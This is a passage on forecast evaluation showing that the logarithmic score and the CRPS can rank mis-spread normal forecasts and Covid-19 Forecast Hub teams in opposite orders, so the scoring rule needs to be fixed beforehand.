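The score also needs to be fixed when all the candidates have the same target, because imperfect forecasts can rank differently under another score, as the two Sydney systems did. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, find the same problem with proper scores for whole distributions. Suppose the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, and two forecasts have the right mean but the wrong spread. Under the logarithmic score, the expected excess loss is 0.81 for the forecast with half the true spread and 0.32 for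 the one with twice the true spread. Under the CRPS the order reverses, with 0.046 for the narrow forecast and 0.092 for the wide one.

Rankings of real forecasts also change with the scoring rule. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading teams in the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub and found that one ranked sixth under the logarithmic score and second under the CRPS, while another went from fourth to eighth.
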